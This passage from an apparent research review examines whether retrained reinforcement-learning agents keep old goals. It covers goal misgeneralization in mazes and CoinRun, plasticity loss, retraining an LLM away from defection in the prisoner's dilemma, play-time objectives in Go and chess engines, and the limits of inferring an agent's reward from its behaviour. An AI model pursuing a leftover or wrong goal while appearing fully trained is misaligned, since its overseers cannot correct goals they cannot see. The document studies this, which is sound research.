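
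The retrained agent in this example would still slightly favour its old goal. A red cross has a value of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 and a red ring has a value of 1, so the agent would choose the cross in about 56 per cent of the cases where it chose either. Reversing the order of training would swap the values of cross and ring. If the two goals shared no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order. This fits the weak effect of order that Brown and Young observed in such cases.

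The real agents' features didn't learn equally fast, so Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value to their data, 57 numbers in all. The model's error, measured as the distance between its predicted choices and the observed ones, was 0.151, against 0.368 for random guessing and 0.204 for a version that used only the latest goal. Earlier training clearly matters. But a version that used both goals and left out their order had an error of 0.153, almost as good as the full model.

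That near-tie partly reflects the choice of agents, since some trained on only one goal and the order of goals could not matter for them. When Brown and Young fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and used them to predict agents with two, the gap widened to 0.185 against 0.202. Even so, the evidence that a first goal has a lasting effect is much stronger than the evidence that it has a special influence because it came first.

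### What the new reward leaves alone

In the basic version of this experiment, an agent could keep its old preference without losing any reward. An agent retrained on a red cross never met a blue diamond during the second stage, so the new reward didn't oppose its preference for blue diamonds. The same gap in the reward allowed the CoinRun agents to run past the coin. The result doesn't show that an old preference would persist under a reward that punished it.

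The model predicts that retraining lowers an old value when pursuing it conflicts with the new objective. Suppose the agent trained on a red cross is retrained on a red ring, with a red cross in the maze as a distractor. Going to the cross now takes the agent away from its reward. In the first step of retraining, the value of cross falls by about 0.5 units for every 0.7 that ring gains, while red gains less than 0.2. Without the distractor, cross would keep its value and red would gain as much as ring.

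The same reasoning suggests an experiment in Go. Suppose a trainer takes an agent that learned to maximise its points margin and retrains it only to win. If it still risks a narrow lead to get a larger one, it will lose games, and training should correct the habit. But taking a few extra points when the win is already safe doesn't lose games, so that habit could survive for a long time. An agent that learned to win and is retrained on the margin should keep less of its old behaviour, because it loses reward with every slack move (one that gives up points without endangering the win). If this is right, the first agent should make fewer slack moves than one trained only to win, while the second should end up much like any other agent trained on the margin.

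Training also has to include enough situations where the goals conflict. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation distinguishing if an agent can act optimally for the wrong goal and still do badly on the right one. They assume that rewards are scaled from 0 to 1 and that training stops once the agent's average reward is within a set tolerance of the best possible. They proved that if the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than that tolerance, an agent can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as fully trained. For example, if the goals conflict in one game out of a hundred, an agent that fails completely in those games loses at most 0.01 on average.

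The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the amount of contrary experience an agent needs seems to vary a lot. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level learned to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training.

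Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the situations with the highest regret, which is the difference between the best reward an agent could have got and the reward it got. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the situations that reveal the mistake. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst-case regret below ε can't lose more than ε of reward by pursuing the wrong goal, whatever mixture of situations it faces. Existing methods don't always keep regret that low, but in the tests they were more robust than ordinary training. A trainer who changes a board game's score setting could apply the idea by starting many games from positions where the best move differs between the old and new settings, since self-play may seldom reach those positions.

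Brown and Young's experiment has other limits. They trained each agent only once, from a single random seed. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes serve much the same purpose as repeat runs, which is reasonable for the averages but not for single agents, such as the one that kept its preference for blue diamonds. All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm. The second stage always lasted 3 million steps, so the leftover preferences might fade with longer training, and Brown and Young mention research that suggests this. Walking through a small maze also takes little skill, so the experiment can't show whether an old goal would damage an agent's understanding of a difficult game.

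### A preference, or a network that is harder to change?

Earlier training could also affect later learning without leaving any preference. The network may have lost some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) described primacy bias, a tendency to fit early experience so closely that it damages later learning. In an extreme test, they trained agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They adjusted one agent's network once per step, as usual. They stopped another after its first 100 steps, adjusted its network 100,000 times on that small sample, and then let it continue normally. The second agent still hadn't recovered after nearly a million further steps.

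They then tested whether poor data had caused the damage. An agent that made nine adjustments per step performed poorly, but when they gave its data to a new agent with a fresh network, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The data had been good enough, and the old network could no longer learn from it. In the tandem experiments, passive agents learned badly from another agent's games, but collecting their own data largely fixed the problem. The fresh agent also went on to collect its own data, which may explain why it learned well.

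The remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network to random values while keeping the stored data. On 26 Atari games, this raised a typical score from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated robot tasks, it raised the scores of two other algorithms from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Discarding the stored data as well seriously hurt performance.

Later researchers have mostly stopped blaming early overfitting. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they now look for measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that no longer respond to any input, growing parameters, or internal features that become redundant. The cause is still unknown, and *AltNet* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to tell directly whether a network has lost plasticity. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia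 and colleagues (2026) also describe the causes as not clearly identified. They studied a continuous-action version of PPO, the algorithm Brown and Young used, and found that the amount of randomness in the agent's actions had a significant effect.

General loss of plasticity doesn't explain the maze results well. It should make a network worse at learning any new goal, but the retrained agents erred towards the colour and shape of their own first goal. They were also slow to value a new shape mainly when the old and new goals shared a colour. Agents whose goals had nothing in common had just as much earlier training, yet they valued the new features much more. Their rewards often dropped when the goal changed but usually recovered quickly, so their networks could still learn.

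Gradient starvation, a more specific effect, fits better. A network learns from its errors, and once one feature is enough to get the answer right, it makes few errors from which to learn another. An agent that already goes toward red will reach a red ring without using its shape. Brown and Young regard their results as consistent with both gradient starvation and loss of plasticity. Gradient starvation is also compatible with a leftover preference, because it explains how an old preference could prevent a new one from forming.

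Quick recovery doesn't rule out every form of plasticity loss. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes a network that fails to fit its new training data from one that fits the data but generalises badly because of where it started. The retrained maze agents could have the second problem, since they reached the new goal in training and behaved differently from fresh agents only when they met other objects. It would be fair to call this plasticity loss, but the term leaves out the most informative part of the result, that the first goal predicts how the agent will generalise.

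Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn, could easily be mistaken for a lasting disposition in a board game. If a Go agent retrained from points to wins played worse than one trained on wins from the start, lost plasticity would explain the result as well as a lasting preference for points. A comparison with agents that had trained equally long on a different first objective could help, but equal time doesn't guarantee equal plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that most of the loss happened early in training, and that noise in an agent's observations or actions could speed it up in harder tasks and slow it down in easier ones. A difference in what the agents played for would be stronger evidence of a disposition. If agents first trained on points kept collecting them after a win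 was secure, and equally weak agents with another history didn't, plasticity loss alone would be a poor explanation.

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) moved AlphaZero-style networks between board games and between variants of one game, including variants with different victory conditions. They trained some of the networks further. A transferred network begins the new game with value estimates learned under the old victory condition. They did this to save training time rather than to look for old preferences. Using the same method to move a network to a version of its game in which the usual winner loses would directly test Marcus's suggestion that an agent might need to start again to play to lose.

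### New rewards for a Craftax agent

An experiment with a larger agent suggests that some changes of objective need very little relearning. A researcher trained an agent with about 5 million parameters for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent earned rewards for many achievements, such as crafting tools and fighting monsters. The researcher then tried to make it pursue a different objective.

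The first approach was to find the agent's current goal inside the network and replace it. Probes of the network could predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather, but probes given only the game state were about as accurate, so there was no sign of a separately stored goal. Pushing the network's internal activity in the directions the probes had found didn't change what the agent pursued.

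Changing the parameters worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the network. They then transferred to the original agent only the parameters that had changed most. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 parameters, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. Many of the same parameters changed in five copies retrained on the same reward. When the researcher transferred the changes for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

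This agent was clearly still plastic enough after a billion steps to take on a new objective. But the penalty on large changes encouraged small adjustments, and most of the new rewards were for things the agent already did on the way to its achievements. The researcher suspects that retraining strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, instead of giving the agent a new goal to plan towards. The tests measured how much of the new reward the agent collected, not how much of its old behaviour remained, so they can't show whether the old objective was gone or merely outweighed.

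### Unlearning a selfish strategy

In the maze, the new reward mostly left the old preference alone. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, studied a case where it attacked the old preference directly. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained it to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect:

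| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 4 for the other |
| Defect | 4 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always scores higher by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt left out the game's name and used "action1" and "action2" for the moves, so that the model couldn't simply recall what it had read about the dilemma.

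The model learned to defect when trained on its own payoff. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on two moral rewards. One subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. The other was the sum of both players' payoffs. To test whether further training could undo a selfish strategy, they trained some models on the model's own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. They call this unlearning, meaning a change in the model's priorities rather than the removal of knowledge.

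The models gave up the selfish strategy "to some extent", but by the end of training they cooperated less than models that had trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. The difference could be a remnant of selfishness, but it could equally be due to less practice, because the retrained models had spent only half as long on the moral reward. Training another group for just 500 episodes, all on the moral reward, would have helped to separate these explanations, as would longer retraining.

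The size of the gap after training is also unclear. Tennant and colleagues write that the retrained models then played similarly to the purely moral ones. But they report that models trained on anything other than a purely moral reward did worse by moral standards and cooperated less, and that group seems to include the retrained models. The results are averages over five runs.

Tennant and colleagues tested their models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games with different payoffs, such as Chicken and Stag Hunt, using new names for the moves. Each model behaved in much the same way in all five games, so what it had learned was not tied to the prisoner's dilemma. Models trained not to defect against a cooperator almost never defected against one in any of the games. However, when the researchers kept the original names and swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, which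 shows that some of what they had learned was tied to the words.

Models rewarded for the total payoff also carried over a strategy that didn't always maximize it. They cooperated almost every time, even in games where the players could get the highest total only if somebody defected. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a bias towards cooperation or couldn't take the other player's last move into account. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only game they had trained on, cooperating always raises the total, so they had no incentive to learn the difference between cooperating and maximizing the total.

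## Measuring a disposition while holding the network fixed

Retraining an agent on a new objective changes both its knowledge and its preferences, so either could explain a later difference in its play. Several open-source game programs let the user change the objective used during play without changing any of the network's parameters. Their networks predict more than one quantity, and the search combines the predictions into whatever the user wants it to maximise. The network's knowledge stays the same, so any change in play comes from the new objective.

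### Bonus points in SAI

SAI's S-shaped curve gives the chance of winning for any number x of bonus points awarded to the player whose turn it is:

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, k is the komi (positive for White, negative for Black), and a higher β means a more settled game. *SAI* gives a useful range for β from about 0.01, for very weak players starting a game on the full board, to about 10 at the end of a game, when a single point switches the result. A player who wants to win by n points can maximise ρ(−n) instead of ρ(0).

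Two settings, λ and μ, with 0 ≤ μ ≤ λ ≤ 1, turn this curve into a family of play-time objectives. Each setting specifies a points handicap. A setting of 0 means no handicap, 1 means a handicap large enough to make the current position even, and values in between move the chance of winning part of the way to 50 per cent. For a player who is behind, the handicap is a bonus. The search values each future position by the player's chance of winning from it, averaged over the handicaps between the ones set by μ and λ.

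The program calculates the handicaps at the current position and uses them for the whole search. If it recalculated them for each future position, a blunder that put the player behind would earn a bonus and look less harmful than it was.

Suppose a player leads by 10 points. One move keeps the whole lead but leaves the game unsettled (β = 0.3). Another gives up two points and settles the game somewhat (β = 0.5). With these invented estimates, the objectives give:

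| Objective | Keep the 10-point lead | Give up two points |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 (win) | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 (average over handicaps from 0 to 10) | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 (win with a 10-point handicap) | 50.0% | 26.9% |

The agent gives up the two points when its objective is only to win, and it keeps them under the other objectives. The network's estimates are identical in all three rows.

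The effect on real games can be large. In tests of the 9×9 version of *SAI*, three strong networks each played 400 games against each opponent under each of nine combinations of the search settings λ and μ. As White against a much weaker network, they won 97.2 per cent of their games under the ordinary objective and 80.8 per cent with both settings at 1, but their average winning margin rose from 7.5 points to 31.2.

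The same settings are dangerous for a player who is behind, because the bonus makes a lost position look even. When the networks played Black against themselves, setting λ to 1 and μ to 0.5 cut Black's win rate from 30.0 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The team then applied the settings only in positions where the network estimated at least a 50 per cent chance of winning, and Black's win rate recovered to 26.8 per cent.

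In self-play training, the team mostly kept μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1, because higher values seemed to weaken the agent. SAI's networks therefore learned from games played almost entirely to win, and most of SAI's tendency to play for points comes from the search. Someone who saw only the finished games could easily attribute that tendency to the training.

### Points and opponents in KataGo

KataGo's search maximises a utility that combines winning with points. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* defines it for a final margin x as:

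utility = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, c sets the importance of points, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of each search. The curve is steepest at x₀, so it rewards KataGo for picking up likely points near its current prediction but adds little reward for pursuing a huge margin.

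With c = 0.4 on a full-size board, finishing 5 points above the prediction adds about 0.066, which is worth as much as an extra 3.3 percentage points of winning chance. Finishing 50 points above the prediction adds about 0.31, less than five times as much.

The network predicts the winner and the final margin separately, so setting c to 0 would make KataGo's search optimize only for winning, without retraining. But KataGo used the same utility in self-play, with c at 0.5 for the first two days of its main run and 0.4 afterwards. Its policy learned to imitate searches that rewarded points, and changing c later doesn't change that policy.

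KataGo's score predictions also come from games between players that gave points a particular weight. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's programmer, who posts as lightvector, imagines a position that the program loses by 20 points on average. A simple move would lose by only about four, but the program prefers a complicated move that offers a slim chance of winning and usually loses by more. A prediction of −20 would be accurate for the program's own games, but it partly reflects what the program was trying to achieve.

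KataGo has a second adjustment, which indicates to the network which player is stronger. According to *KataGo new run* (lightvector, 2020), the network learned to use it from a small share of training games in which one side searched more than the other but started at a disadvantage, such as extra stones for the opponent. An additional input indicated which side the network was playing. The network learned that messy positions favour the side that searches more, so its policy became more aggressive for that side and more solid for the other.

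During play, both sides of the search get the usual amount of computation, and only the input changes. The new style was noticeable in games where Black started with several extra stones. KataGo stopped opening these games by invading all four corners, though it still tended to play the same corner move in even games.

lightvector describes this as a change of goal, since the search now looks for positions that a strong player would win against a weak one. It could equally be the old goal combined with a different belief about the opponent. The input changes the policy, the predicted winner and the predicted margin all at once, so it is less useful than c for separating preferences from knowledge. It also works only with networks trained to use it. *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo's sample configuration file, lets the user fix the strength difference anywhere from −3 to 3. By default, the program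 adjusts it automatically in handicap games, so an experimenter would need to turn that off.

### Draws, contempt and delay in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method. Since February 2019, its network has predicted separate chances of a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L). If a draw is worth d, the value of a position is:

value = W − L + d·D

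The search can apply any draw value d to the same win, draw and loss predictions. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), the developers added a draw setting in March 2020 and later simplified it. The setting now scores draws from White's point of view. A value of 0 gives ordinary scoring, and −1 suits Armageddon games, in which Black wins the match with a draw.

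The original draw setting had little effect on the openings the program chose, and the formula suggests why. If two openings lead to draws 60 and 58 per cent of the time, lowering d from 0 to −0.5 changes the comparison between them by only 0.01. A test of draw aversion therefore needs positions where the available moves lead to draws at very different rates.

The developers also trained one experimental network entirely on Armageddon games, a rare case of training with a different draw value in ordinary chess. Comparing its choices with those of a normally trained network could have been a good experiment, but the post doesn't make that comparison. It reports only that performance suffered because White had too little chance of winning from the starting position.

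In chess programming, contempt means playing for complications against a weaker opponent instead of accepting a draw. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes it as telling Leela that its opponent is rated, for instance, 400 points lower and asking for the best winning chances. The program converts the rating gap into adjusted chances of a win, draw and loss. Because this changes the forecast, an experimenter who wants to vary only the objective should leave contempt at zero and use the draw setting, which changes how much a forecast draw is worth.

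Contempt doesn't change the policy, which largely determines the result of a short search. The developers therefore recommend searching at least 10,000 positions per move, and Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) repeats the advice.

Since April 2020, the network has also predicted how many moves remain in the game. A search setting can use this prediction to favor a quicker win once the value estimate passes a threshold. Comparing play with the setting on and off would help to explain slack moves in chess. If an agent delays a win with the setting off and finishes promptly with it on, the network was already able to guide the search to the faster win, but the ordinary objective did not reward winning sooner.

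### Crossing training with play

An adjustable search makes it possible to vary the training objective and the play-time objective independently. Suppose a trainer produces two chess networks that both predict W, D and L. The midpoint network trains with draws worth 0, and the penalty network trains with draws costing each player 0.5. The experimenter then searches the same test positions with each network under both draw values. In every position, the agent can choose between a drawish move and a riskier one. The table gives invented figures for how often it picks the drawish move:

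| | Searched with draws at 0 | Searched with draws at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint network | 70% | 40% |
| Penalty network | 60% | 30% |

Penalising draws during play makes either network pick the drawish move 30 percentage points less often, which is the play-time effect. Under either play-time objective, the penalty network picks that move 10 points less often than the midpoint network, and this difference is the lasting effect of training. Someone who compared each network only under its own training objective would see 70 per cent for the midpoint network and 30 per cent for the penalty network, and might attribute the whole 40-point gap to a disposition in the network.

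When draws count against both players, their rewards no longer add up to zero, so the search needs an assumption about what a draw is worth to the opponent. That assumption must be the same for both networks, or it would become another difference between them.

Real results might not add up so neatly. Suppose the penalty network chose the drawish move 60 per cent of the time with draws at 0 and 45 per cent with the penalty. It would then look more averse to draws than the midpoint network with draws at 0, but less averse with the penalty, and a single figure for the residue would be misleading. This could happen if the penalty network is worse at telling which moves are drawish, so that its choices respond less to the draw value.

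Researchers could run a similar experiment in Go by training KataGo networks with c at 0 and at 0.4, searching with each network at both values, and counting slack moves. This would separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the search setting. The blind review of SAI and Leela Zero mixed these two effects together.

A residue of 10 points would not yet establish a disposition. Like the draw-averse agent in the earlier example, the penalty network may have had little practice at holding drawn endgames. It could then overrate the risk of losing them and avoid drawish moves even without an aversion to draws. Suppose the midpoint network gives a drawish move a 5 per cent chance of winning, 90 per cent of drawing and 5 per cent of losing, while the penalty network gives it 5, 75 and 20. With draws worth 0, the move's value is 0 for the midpoint network and −0.15 for the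 penalty network. If both networks value a riskier move at −0.10, the midpoint network chooses the drawish move and the penalty network chooses the riskier one, although both searches now maximise the same quantity.

The experimenter could compare the networks only in positions where they predict nearly the same chances for every move. But a long search that receives the same predictions and maximises the same objective should also choose the same move. The predictions would have to agree throughout the search, not just for the first move. Once they do, old training could affect the choice mainly through the policy.

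Running the test at several search sizes would help show whether the residue comes from the policy or the value estimates. If it fell from 10 points at 1,000 positions per move to two points at 100,000, most of it probably came from the policy. If it stayed at 10, the value estimates would be the more likely source. A more direct check would be to search with one network's policy and the other's value estimates, and then swap them. SAI's developers suspect that the policy alone can account for a lot of skill. Their networks still won many games with λ and μ at 1, even though the estimated chance of winning then stayed close to 50 per cent.

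Even a tendency in the policy might come from mistaken estimates of which moves deserve attention. It is harder to say whether any pattern of choices could establish what an agent is aiming for, but other measurements can at least narrow down the explanations.

### Measuring more than the chosen move

The policies can be compared directly on the same positions, with the search switched off. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

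D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p and q are the two policies and the sum runs over the legal moves. If one policy splits its probability 70–30 between two moves and the other 60–40, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. If the splits are 90–10 and 10–90, it is about 1.76 nats. The measure detects differences too small to change the chosen move. KataGo uses it to find positions where the search disagreed with the policy, and according to its documentation, such positions then appear more often in training.

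But divergence doesn't show what a policy favours, and chance alone can make it large. According to the same documentation, AlphaZero's search tends to reinforce whichever move the policy already gives the highest probability, even when other moves are equally good. KataGo counteracts this by slightly flattening the policy at the start of each search. The baseline therefore has to be the divergence between networks trained under the same objective.

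For chess, the draw value at which an agent becomes indifferent between two moves is easier to interpret. It follows from setting the two values equal:

d* = [(W₂ − L₂) − (W₁ − L₁)] / (D₁ − D₂)

For the earlier choice between a safe move and a sharp one, the formula gives a threshold of −0.125. The sharp move is better when a draw is valued below that.

The experimenter can lower d gradually and record where the agent switches to the sharp move. If it switches at −0.05, it takes the sharp move at draw values where its own estimates favour the safe one. Just below −0.05, that choice gives up about 0.06 in expected reward by those estimates, which gives the size of the bias as well as its direction. The calculation controls for differences between the two networks' estimates for these moves, provided that the estimates come from the same search as the choice. It can't detect a bias in the estimates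 themselves, so an agent that overestimated the danger of every drawn position would still pass the test.

Solved endgames can reveal that sort of error. Chess has tablebases, and Go has exact solvers for some endgames. Husna and Müller used one of these solvers in *Analysing KataGo* (2025, first presented in 2024). Their solver handles boards where secure stones divide the territory still in dispute into separate areas. It analyses each area, works out how much each move would improve the position, and searches further only when no move is clearly best.

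The harder test set has 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. Without search, a strong KataGo network chose a correct move in 58.2 per cent of them and a weak one in 40 per cent. A search of 100 visits raised these figures to 73.6 and 43.6 per cent. The easier set has 126 positions, produced by playing out such endgames perfectly. The strong network chose a correct move in 98.3 per cent of these with 100 visits. In matches against the solver from these easier positions, with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win 90.8 per cent of the time.

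More search didn't always help. Husna and Müller repeatedly doubled the amount of search, up to 102,400 visits, and the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move with a moderate search but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Its estimated chance of winning was high for both winning and losing moves, so the estimates didn't distinguish between them.

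KataGo also often won without choosing the most valuable move. In one group of 345 positions, the strong network with 100 visits always found a move good enough against perfect play, but found the most valuable move only 73.8 per cent of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and doesn't learn small differences in move strength. That resembles a disposition, but their other observations point to a lack of knowledge. The network hadn't learned the correct relative values of moves in some long corridors, and it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. They say their experiments weren't detailed enough to explain the pattern.

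They propose measuring the errors separately for winning moves, whose estimated chance of winning should approach 1, and losing moves, whose chance should approach 0. Errors could also be separated by outcome when comparing score settings. If the penalty network made larger errors than the midpoint network in drawn endgames but not in won or lost ones, its training would have left a specific gap in what it learned. The direction of the errors matters too, because the invented example above requires the penalty network to underrate drawn positions.

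These tests have two limitations. A value estimate predicts the results of games between players like the agent, so in endgames that the agent plays badly, it can differ somewhat from a perfect solver's evaluation without being wrong. Also, accuracy in endgames with few pieces doesn't guarantee accuracy in the middle of a game.

Measuring how quickly a network relearns gives information that testing a frozen network can't. The experimenter could train copies of the penalty network and a comparison network on the same new objective, then count the games each needs before its choices match those of agents trained on that objective from the start. If the penalty network took 300,000 games to accept good draws and the comparison network took 200,000, something from the penalty network's earlier training would be slowing it down. The comparison network needs equally long earlier training on some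 other objective, because long training can itself reduce a network's ability to learn (loss of plasticity).

### Fair comparisons between runs

Each of these measurements needs several training runs per objective, started from different random seeds. Suppose that, among runs with the same objective, the rate of choosing the drawish move has a standard deviation of eight percentage points. With two runs per objective, the standard error of the gap between the groups would be eight points, almost as large as the invented residue of 10. With eight runs per objective, it would fall to four. Adding test positions wouldn't solve the problem, because it would only measure the same few networks more precisely.

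The two full training runs of SAI on the 9×9 board had essentially the same objective, and both estimated the fair komi at 7 points. But their final networks preferred different opening moves, much as the AlphaZero runs diverged in the Ruy Lopez. The SAI runs also differed in network size and amount of search, so random seeds may not explain the whole difference.

The networks should also be equally strong, and their self-play ratings can't establish that. Wang (2021), in *Searching by learning*, trained AlphaZero-like agents on small versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, a game of getting four stones in a row. Wang compared four ways of combining the policy and value losses, with eight runs for each. The ratings in a run came only from games within that run, so agents with the same rating in different runs could differ in strength. To compare them directly, Wang entered the 32 final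 agents for each game and board size in a tournament with a random player, in which every pair met 20 times.

In three of the six combinations of game and board size, the strongest agents had trained on the value loss alone. Larger rewards increase the value loss relative to the policy loss, so a new score setting could make an agent stronger or weaker just by changing that balance, unless the trainer reweights the two losses.

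Gaps between self-play ratings can grow too large to check by playing games. The two KataGo networks in the Alberta study were rated about 13,489 and 7,098, which, taken literally, means odds of roughly ten thousand trillion to one. SAI's developers avoided relying on chains of ratings by matching about 1,000 networks against various opponents, including networks from the other run, in some 13,000 pairings. They still found groups of three in which the first network beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, a pattern that a single rating per network can't represent.

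Equal ratings don't guarantee equal knowledge either. SAI's developers note that an unusual opening can make up for weaker play later in the game. Husna and Müller also cite another team that trained opponents to exploit particular weaknesses in KataGo. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, even when it used some search. The experimenter therefore still needs the endgame tests after matching the networks for strength. Matching for strength can also leave one network with much more training than the other, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with networks matched for training.

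Finally, the agents need the same amount of search in every position, and default settings can prevent this. KataGo's sample configuration cuts the search to 40 per cent of its normal size when the program is winning overwhelmingly, to save human opponents time, and makes further cuts after the opponent passes. The file includes advice to disable these features in controlled matches. If an experiment on slack moves left them on, the agent would search less in the positions where slack moves occur, and researchers could mistake the result for indifference to points.

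## Can knowledge and tendency be told apart?

A chess agent can enter a drawish endgame or play a sharper line, and it plays the sharper line. It may dislike draws, or it may wrongly expect to lose the endgame. Suppose that the endgame really gives a 5 per cent chance of winning, 90 of drawing and 5 of losing, and that the agent correctly gives the sharp line 40, 10 and 50. All three agents below would make the same choice:

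| Agent | Value of a draw | Forecast for the endgame (win/draw/loss, %) | Endgame | Sharp line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes draws | −0.20 | 5/90/5 | −0.180 | −0.120 |
| Expects to lose | 0 | 5/75/20 | −0.150 | −0.100 |
| Likes draws but expects to lose | +0.05 | 5/75/20 | −0.113 | −0.095 |

The third agent avoids a draw even though it values draws above the midpoint. Watching more games helps only if the observer assumes something about how the agent's draw value and forecast errors carry over between positions. Suppose the draw value never changes and the agent's forecasts for pawn endings are right. Its choices in pawn endings then reveal the draw value, which the observer can use to work out its forecasts elsewhere. Without such an assumption, the observer can make any draw value fit the agent's choices by adjusting the forecasts for each position.

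### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, with noticing that infinitely many rewards can fit one policy. For example, a reward that never varies makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. This ambiguity arises even when the agent makes no mistakes.

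Some of the ambiguity about an agent's reward is harmless, such as the difference between scoring chess with 1, ½ and 0 and with +1, 0 and −1. The rest comes from limited observations. If we observe an agent only in positions where nobody can draw, we can't learn how it values draws. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the earlier theorem on reward shaping to describe all the reward changes that leave the best policies for a task unchanged. It notes that researchers commonly add assumptions until only one reward fits.

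More data won't always help. In a numerical example, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the inference method an agent's exact policy and the exact workings of its environment. The method still finds the wrong reward, although that reward produces nearly the same policy.

The answer also depends on what the observer assumes about how the agent plans. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tries to infer one reward shared by several experts who discount the future differently. In its main tests, a reward could reproduce the experts' policies only if the assumed discount factors were correct. With two experts in a toy environment, the researchers found a reward that fitted every combination of discount factors that they tried, but about 40 per cent of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

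*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes how two very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. An agent in a small grid earned 1 for covering a goal block. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward, and it learned to output about 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which worked because the agent hides the block by covering it. Agents trained on the true and learned rewards did almost equally well, even in a version with two goal blocks. But if the grid had contained an object that deleted every goal block, an agent trained on the learned reward would have gone straight to it. The researchers found this mismatch, which the agents' play would not have revealed, by feeding altered images to the reward network.

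### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

The problem gets worse when the agent can make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine a unique combination of reward and planning method. They call whatever turns a reward R into a policy π a planner, p, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. In the chess example, the draw value belongs to the reward and the forecasts belong to the planner. Their argument, which gives the observer complete knowledge of the policy and the environment, goes as follows:

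1. Any reward fits any policy, because the planner could ignore its reward and always produce π.
2. Preferring simple explanations ought to exclude such tricks. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
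3. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra instructions build them from the policy. One is an agent that has no preferences and simply follows π. Another is an agent whose only reward is for making the moves in π.
4. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. An agent that tries to win and plans well is therefore about as simple as one that tries to lose and plans so perversely that it wins.
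5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

The first step is a simple proof. Steps 2 to 4 require a programming language that can express these operations briefly, because someone could always invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the last step as a conjecture, and their evidence for it concerns people. Human biases take a lot of information to describe, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't solve the problem.

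They conclude that an observer needs assumptions, which observation can't supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions.

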